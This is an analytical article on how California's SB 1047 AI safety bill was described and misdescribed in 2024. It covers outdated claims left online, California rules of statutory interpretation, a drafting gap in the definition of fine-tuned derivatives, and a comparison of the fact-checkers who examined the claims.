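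Commentators also inferred motives for repeating old claims. Lovely accused opponents of choosing "personal profits" over truth. Andreessen Horowitz's financial interest is documented, but a financial interest does not show that a speaker knew a statement was false. The sponsors' *Setting the Record Straight* was more careful and left open whether the members of Congress had repeated industry arguments intentionally. The passages quoted above from Lofgren's first two letters give no sign that she knew the guidance clause had changed.

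Some opponents updated their arguments. R Street's coalition letter of 27 August acknowledged that supporters had adopted amendments "in good faith", and objected instead that the bill still regulated the development of models. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz also addressed the amended text, dismissing the August changes as "window dressing", according to SC Media.

### Old descriptions still online in 2025 and 2026

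Several outdated descriptions remained on the web long after the veto:

- Opportunity Now still had Lofgren's claim about guidance online in March 2025.
- Lumenova AI (2024), a company blog dated 27 June 2024, describes the limited duty exemption and "covered guidance", both of which the 20 June text had dropped. It was online in November 2025.
- Foley & Lardner's July 2024 summary still described the Frontier Model Division in March 2026.
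- ASIS International had not corrected its article by June 2026.
- Andreessen Horowitz had not added a correction to the interview with Midha by August 2026.

Apart from the Opportunity Now page, whose posting date is unclear, these are 2024 publications that nobody updated. Publishers do not normally rewrite old articles when a bill changes, and the Foley & Lardner summary was accurate about the Division when the firm wrote it. But the firm later added a note at the top about the veto, so a reader could easily conclude that the rest was also up to date and that Newsom had vetoed a bill that included a Frontier Model Division.

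Lofgren's letters also stayed in circulation. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) was still online in August 2026. It quotes her referring to what she had said "in my letters on the matter" and lists the joint letter of 15 August without noting that the letter's sentence on guidance was wrong.

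## How to tell a misrepresentation from a reasonable reading

A statement about SB 1047 counts as a misrepresentation here if no reasonable reading of the bill's text at the time supports it, whether or not the speaker knew that. Many of the disputed statements fell between lies and accurate summaries. Some gave one of two possible meanings of an unclear clause, and others presented a plausible fear as a legal duty.

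### Four questions to ask of a claim

1. Does the claim match words in the text then in print?
2. Does it survive the bill's definitions and exceptions?
3. Does it state a possible outcome as a certain one?
4. Did its author keep it after a correction?

The questions about wording and definitions test whether a claim is accurate. A claim that is wrong only in its certainty is an exaggeration, and adding "could" or "might" would usually fix it. Keeping a claim after a correction suggests carelessness or bad faith only if the correction was right. Andreessen Horowitz, for instance, had good reason to reject Wiener's statement that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million.

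The table applies the questions to three claims from the summer of 2024.

| Question | California Chamber of Commerce's news service, 9 August: developers must make a positive safety determination before training | Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August: the shutdown duty applied to covered models outside the developer's control | Wiener, 1 July: the bill covers only models costing over $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
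| Matches the text in print? | No, the legislature had removed the determination's successor on 20 June | Yes, "a covered model" had no limit | Partly, since fine-tuned models had no minimum cost |
| Survives definitions and exceptions? | No, the step had been optional since 16 April | Arguably, though downloaded copies also counted as derivatives, which did have the limit | No |
| States the possible as certain? | Yes, it turned an option into a requirement | Yes, it called Wiener's reading "not accurate" | Yes, he wrote "only" |
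| Kept after correction? | Yes, Senate staff had contradicted the Chamber's coalition in April | Not applicable, as the legislature fixed the clause that month | No, he mentioned altered models in his next letter |

The Chamber's claim was a misrepresentation, most likely a careless one. Andreessen Horowitz gave a fair reading of a badly drafted clause, though it should have acknowledged the other reading. Wiener's claim falls in between. It was wrong about the text but nearly right in practice, because fine-tuning at the bill's threshold cost tens of millions of dollars.

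### How courts read unclear laws

Whether a reading is reasonable depends largely on whether a court might adopt it. *Jarman v. HCR ManorCare, Inc* (Chin, 2020), an opinion for the California Supreme Court, sets out the usual approach. Judges start with the ordinary meaning of the words in the context of the whole law. If that meaning is clear, they follow it unless it leads to absurd results the legislature did not intend. If the words allow more than one reasonable reading, judges may also consider the law's purpose, its legislative history and public policy.

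The case concerned a law that made nursing homes liable for "up to five hundred dollars" for violating a resident's rights, without specifying whether the limit applied to each violation or to the whole lawsuit. A jury had found 382 violations and awarded $250 for each, or $95,500. The court called the wording "far from clear", compared it with neighbouring clauses that mentioned "each and every" violation, and traced the dollar figure through earlier drafts. It concluded that the limit was $500 per lawsuit. Two of the seven justices disagreed, which shows that experienced judges can apply the same rules to the same sentence and reach opposite conclusions.

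Of the court's two techniques, comparing neighbouring clauses would have supported Andreessen Horowitz's reading of SB 1047's shutdown duty, while considering the purpose stated by committee staff would have supported Wiener's. But a staff comment does not settle a case. In *Jarman*, the court was not persuaded by a single sentence in a committee analysis that described the $500 as a limit "for each violation".

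Judges are supposed to turn to legislative history only when a law's text is unclear, but in practice they use it more freely. In *The California Supreme Court's Unlawful Use of Legislative History*, Carp reviewed the court's term from September 2005 to August 2006. He found four cases in which the court used history to "confirm" the meaning of a law he considered clear, and one in which it used history to change the meaning of such a law. A company's lawyer therefore could not safely ignore SB 1047's amendments and committee analyses, even where the bill's wording looked plain.

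SB 1047 also required courts to construe it liberally. The clause remained in the final, enrolled version, as shown in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024): "This act shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes." Critics could reasonably read this as allowing courts to extend the bill's duties, but such clauses are common. California Globe, a news site, counted 4,630 California statutes containing the phrase "liberally construed".

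They also have limits. In *Jarman*, the resident's side argued that courts must construe laws protecting nursing-home residents liberally, and still lost. In the Supreme Court of California's *Miklosy v. The Regents of the University of California*, two computer scientists accused their employer of punishing them for reporting problems at a nuclear weapons laboratory. The whistleblower law let University of California employees seek damages only if the university had failed to decide their complaint on time, and here it had met the deadline. The scientists argued that a right to sue would serve the law's purpose, but the court answered that a statement of purpose "does not override the express limits" in the text.

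The clause in SB 1047 would therefore have helped the state most where the wording was already unclear. Even there, developers could also have appealed to the bill's purposes. Its opening findings committed the state to securing the benefits of AI as well as avoiding its worst risks, and to keeping computing power accessible to startups and academic researchers.

### Why an author and a lawyer can disagree sincerely

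Wiener usually explained what he had meant a clause to do. But a company's lawyer has to consider how a court might interpret it, and California courts give a bill author's explanation little weight.

The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *California Teachers Assn. v. San Diego Community College Dist.* (1981), about how to calculate part-time teachers' pay. The teachers' union relied on a letter from the bill's author, Senator Rodda, to the governor. The court refused to consider it because nobody could be sure that the legislators who voted for the bill shared his understanding. People who disagreed might also never have had a chance to see such a letter and respond. The court allows exceptions, for example when a legislator recounts the arguments and events that led to an amendment.

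Wiener's letter of 1 July was public, so the worry about secrecy doesn't apply to it, but it did not show that other legislators agreed with him. The parts of his letters that described how amendments came about were more likely to influence a court than his statements about what he believed the bill required.

Suppose a company asked its lawyer whether the July text would let it publish the weights of a model trained with $278 million of computing. The lawyer thinks Wiener's reading of the shutdown clause is probably right, but sees a one in five chance that a court would adopt the stricter reading. From 2026, the maximum penalty for a first violation is 10 per cent of the computing cost, or $27.8 million. If the state was certain to sue, and a court that adopted the stricter reading would impose the maximum, the expected penalty would be about $5.6 million, not counting legal fees or a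 possible order against the company. The lawyer could sensibly advise the company to wait for clearer wording while still thinking Wiener was probably right.

A lawyer who describes the bill's worst case and a bill's author who explains what it was meant to do can both be sincere and still mislead the public. The lawyer's reading becomes a misrepresentation when an opponent presents the worst case as what the bill "will" do. The author makes the opposite mistake by calling an ambiguous clause clear. Amending the text helps more than writing more letters explaining its intent, because the new wording protects a company whatever the author meant.

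### A $1 million fine-tune

A clause's literal meaning can differ greatly from its intended one. Because the $10 million minimum was misplaced in the enrolled text, a fine-tuned copy literally counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

Suppose someone spends $1 million fine-tuning a covered model. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 500,000 chip-hours, or about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 2.4 per cent of the threshold. Read literally, the bill's definitions apply to the resulting copy as follows:

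- **New covered model:** no, because the fine-tuning used too little computing and cost too little.
- **Unmodified copy:** no, because fine-tuning changed the weights.
- **Copy with changes "unrelated to fine-tuning":** no, because fine-tuning was the change.
- **Fine-tuned derivative:** no, because the fine-tuning did not cost more than $10 million.
- **Copy combined with other software:** only if someone has combined it, for instance by building it into an app.

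The last category narrows the gap, since most commercial products combine a model with other software. But if someone only posts the altered weights online, the copy seems to fall outside every category. If it still counted as a covered model because its weights come from the original training, unmodified copies would too, and the bill would not have needed to list them as derivatives.

The literal reading leads to a result that is hard to defend. A developer could train a dangerous model, fine-tune it for $1 million and publish only the altered weights. The bill prohibited the release of a dangerous "covered model or covered model derivative", and on the literal reading this copy is neither. If the developer spent $20 million on the fine-tuning instead, the prohibition would apply. The definitions were almost certainly meant to keep the original developer responsible for a copy until someone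 else had changed it enough to become the developer of a new covered model. A reading that follows that purpose treats the $1 million copy as a derivative.

| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Literal result | Result by purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for $1 million | Neither, unless combined with other software | Derivative |
| 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for $20 million | Derivative | Derivative |
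| 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for $50 million | New covered model | New covered model |
| 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for $7.5 million | Neither, unless combined with other software | Probably derivative |

The last row assumes that the price of computing has fallen to 30 cents per chip-hour. At that price, the fine-tuning costs too little to create a new covered model, but it uses too much computing to create a derivative. Deleting the misplaced $10 million wording would fix the problem in the first row but not in this one.

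California courts can correct drafting errors, but they do so reluctantly. In a case about sentencing repeat offenders, the Supreme Court of California wrote that it may do this when "compelled by necessity and supported by firm evidence of the drafters' true intent". A separate opinion in *Miklosy* urged "great restraint", even though its author thought the court's literal reading "borders on the absurd".

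There is strong evidence of a mistake in SB 1047. The June text, in the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, defined a fine-tuned derivative the same way but without the cost condition, so the $1 million copy would plainly have qualified. The minimum cost in the August text makes sense in the rule for new covered models, where it protects small developers, but it serves no purpose in the definition of a derivative, because the person doing the fine-tuning had no duties there. A court would probably have corrected the mistake in the $1 million case. The case in the last row is harder, because the court would also have had to disregard the limit on computing.

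The bill's wording supported the claim that cheaply altered copies fell outside it, while its purpose supported the claim that the original developer remained responsible for them. A writer who made either claim in September 2024 would not have misrepresented the bill.

### Loopholes the committee staff found

The privacy committee's staff looked for ways developers could exploit the bill's wording. They found three possible loopholes in the 5 June text, but each was weaker than their analysis suggests.

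The most serious loophole was that a developer could claim a copy of its own model was an exempt derivative. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Amended / Bill* (2024) did count any "modified or unmodified copy" as a derivative.

Using a copy of the model would not have removed the developer's pre-training duties, because the developer would already have owed those for the original. The rule on release also required the developer to consider what people might do with "a derivative model based on it". At most, the developer could have argued that the remaining duties did not apply to the copy. A court would probably have rejected that because it led to an absurd result, but the committee was right to rule out the argument.

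Staff also noticed that the definition of "developer" excluded "a computing cluster". They asked whether OpenAI would escape the bill if it bought a cluster and used it only to train its next model. Read literally, the bill would still have covered OpenAI, because it defined a cluster as a set of machines, and a company that owns machines is not itself a set of machines.

The third concern was the word "refrain", which staff thought might require a developer only to try its best not to release a dangerous model. Their dictionary defines it as keeping oneself from doing something, "especially from following a passing impulse".

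Treating "refrain" as less than a prohibition is a poor reading of an ordinary word. A law that says a person "shall" refrain from doing something forbids it, and the dictionary's main definition of "refrain" supports that meaning. The context also supports it, because the word appeared in a list of things that a developer "shall do" before release. The committee's outright prohibition was clearer, but the earlier text very probably prohibited the same conduct.

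### Comparing the fact-checkers

The people who checked claims about SB 1047 used different methods and had different interests. All of them made mistakes.

| Checker | Method | Interest | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener's office | Answered named critics with the intended meaning | Wanted the bill to pass | Wrote that the state could sue only after a catastrophe |
| Assembly privacy committee staff | Explained each change and attached the full text | Defended their own committee's amendments | Wrote that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million |
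| Brookings | Compared opponents' claims with the text | None declared in the outcome | Misdescribed when the state could sue |
| Newsletters | Argued with named people, often clause by clause | Usually open supporters or opponents | Thezvi accused critics of wilfully misreading an exemption that committee staff also misread |
| Law firms | Summarised duties for businesses | Clients who might have to comply | Repeated the flawed definition of a derivative without comment |

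Brookings came closest to an independent check, but it examined only opponents' claims. It corrected claims about perjury by quoting both Wiener's letter and the legal standard, so readers did not have to rely on his word. It did not test his other statements.

The checkers disagreed most about Fei-Fei Li's claim that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI. Wiener and the committee staff said the rule didn't cover copies outside a developer's control, and the journalist Garrison Lovely treated Andreessen Horowitz's similar claim as a lie. Brookings called the question ambiguous and quoted the two conflicting phrases. Its verdict was the most accurate, and its readers could see why the others had reached different verdicts.

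The law firms wrote for businesses that needed to know their duties, so they had less reason to judge anyone's honesty. Davis Wright Tremaine (DWT, 2024) correctly said that developers could be fined only if there was harm or imminent risk, and it listed injunctions separately; Brookings got this distinction wrong. But DWT left copies combined with other software out of its list of derivatives, which made the drafting gap look larger than it was.

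DWT's introduction also made the bill sound stricter than its detailed summary did. The introduction describes developers "determining that the models do not have the capability" to create an unreasonable risk. That resembles the exemption deleted in June more than the enrolled text, which required developers to assess the model and take reasonable care. The firm also wrote that operators of computing clusters would have to stop training "if necessary", when the bill required only that they be able to do so. A short summary can make a duty of care look like a duty to prove safety, even when the writer has no obvious reason to exaggerate.

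Sources with and without an interest in the outcome made mistakes, but those with an interest often erred in their own favour. Wiener's errors tended to make the bill look milder, and Andreessen Horowitz's made it look harsher. Brookings and DWT made a smaller error that favoured neither side, writing that the Board of Frontier Models would revise the bill's thresholds. Under the enrolled text, the Government Operations Agency would have written the new compute thresholds and the Board would have approved them.

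### How people argue about technical bills

Kohler and Klaus (2024) suggest that the bill's drafting helped make it so contentious. Their analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, points to "arguably extraneous provisions such as perjury penalties" and to unfamiliar legal language that might have had far-reaching effects on open models.

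The history of the amendments partly supports this. Many of the most alarming claims concerned the perjury clause, the shutdown definition and the early safety standards, and the legislature removed or rewrote all of these. But familiar language would not have ended the argument. After "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", critics still complained that companies would have to guess what courts would consider reasonable. Clearer drafting also cannot stop people from repeating outdated descriptions of the bill.

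Kohler and Klaus also argue that both sides treated innovation and safety as a simple trade-off, although most of them wanted some of each. They ask opponents of regulation to state how severe, likely and imminent they think AI's harms are, and supporters to state how far they would restrict the development and use of models. In the SB 1047 debate, an opponent who thought catastrophic misuse very unlikely could then have argued that the bill's costs outweighed its benefits, without claiming that it would jail researchers. A supporter willing to block the release of some powerful open models could have defended that choice instead of assuring developers that little would change.

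Third, Kohler and Klaus suggest that debates should start from existing law. Developers already have a duty to take reasonable care, so in their view the debate should be less about whether to impose liability and more about what standards developers should meet. This usefully corrects claims that SB 1047 invented liability for AI, but it makes existing law sound more settled than it was, especially on liability for misuse by strangers.

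The analysis draws lessons from a single bill and does not measure what changed anyone's mind. Competing polls on SB 1047 differed by 75 points in net support, which gives a rough idea of how much the description of a bill can matter. Sampling and timing may explain part of that gap, but the wording probably explains most of it.
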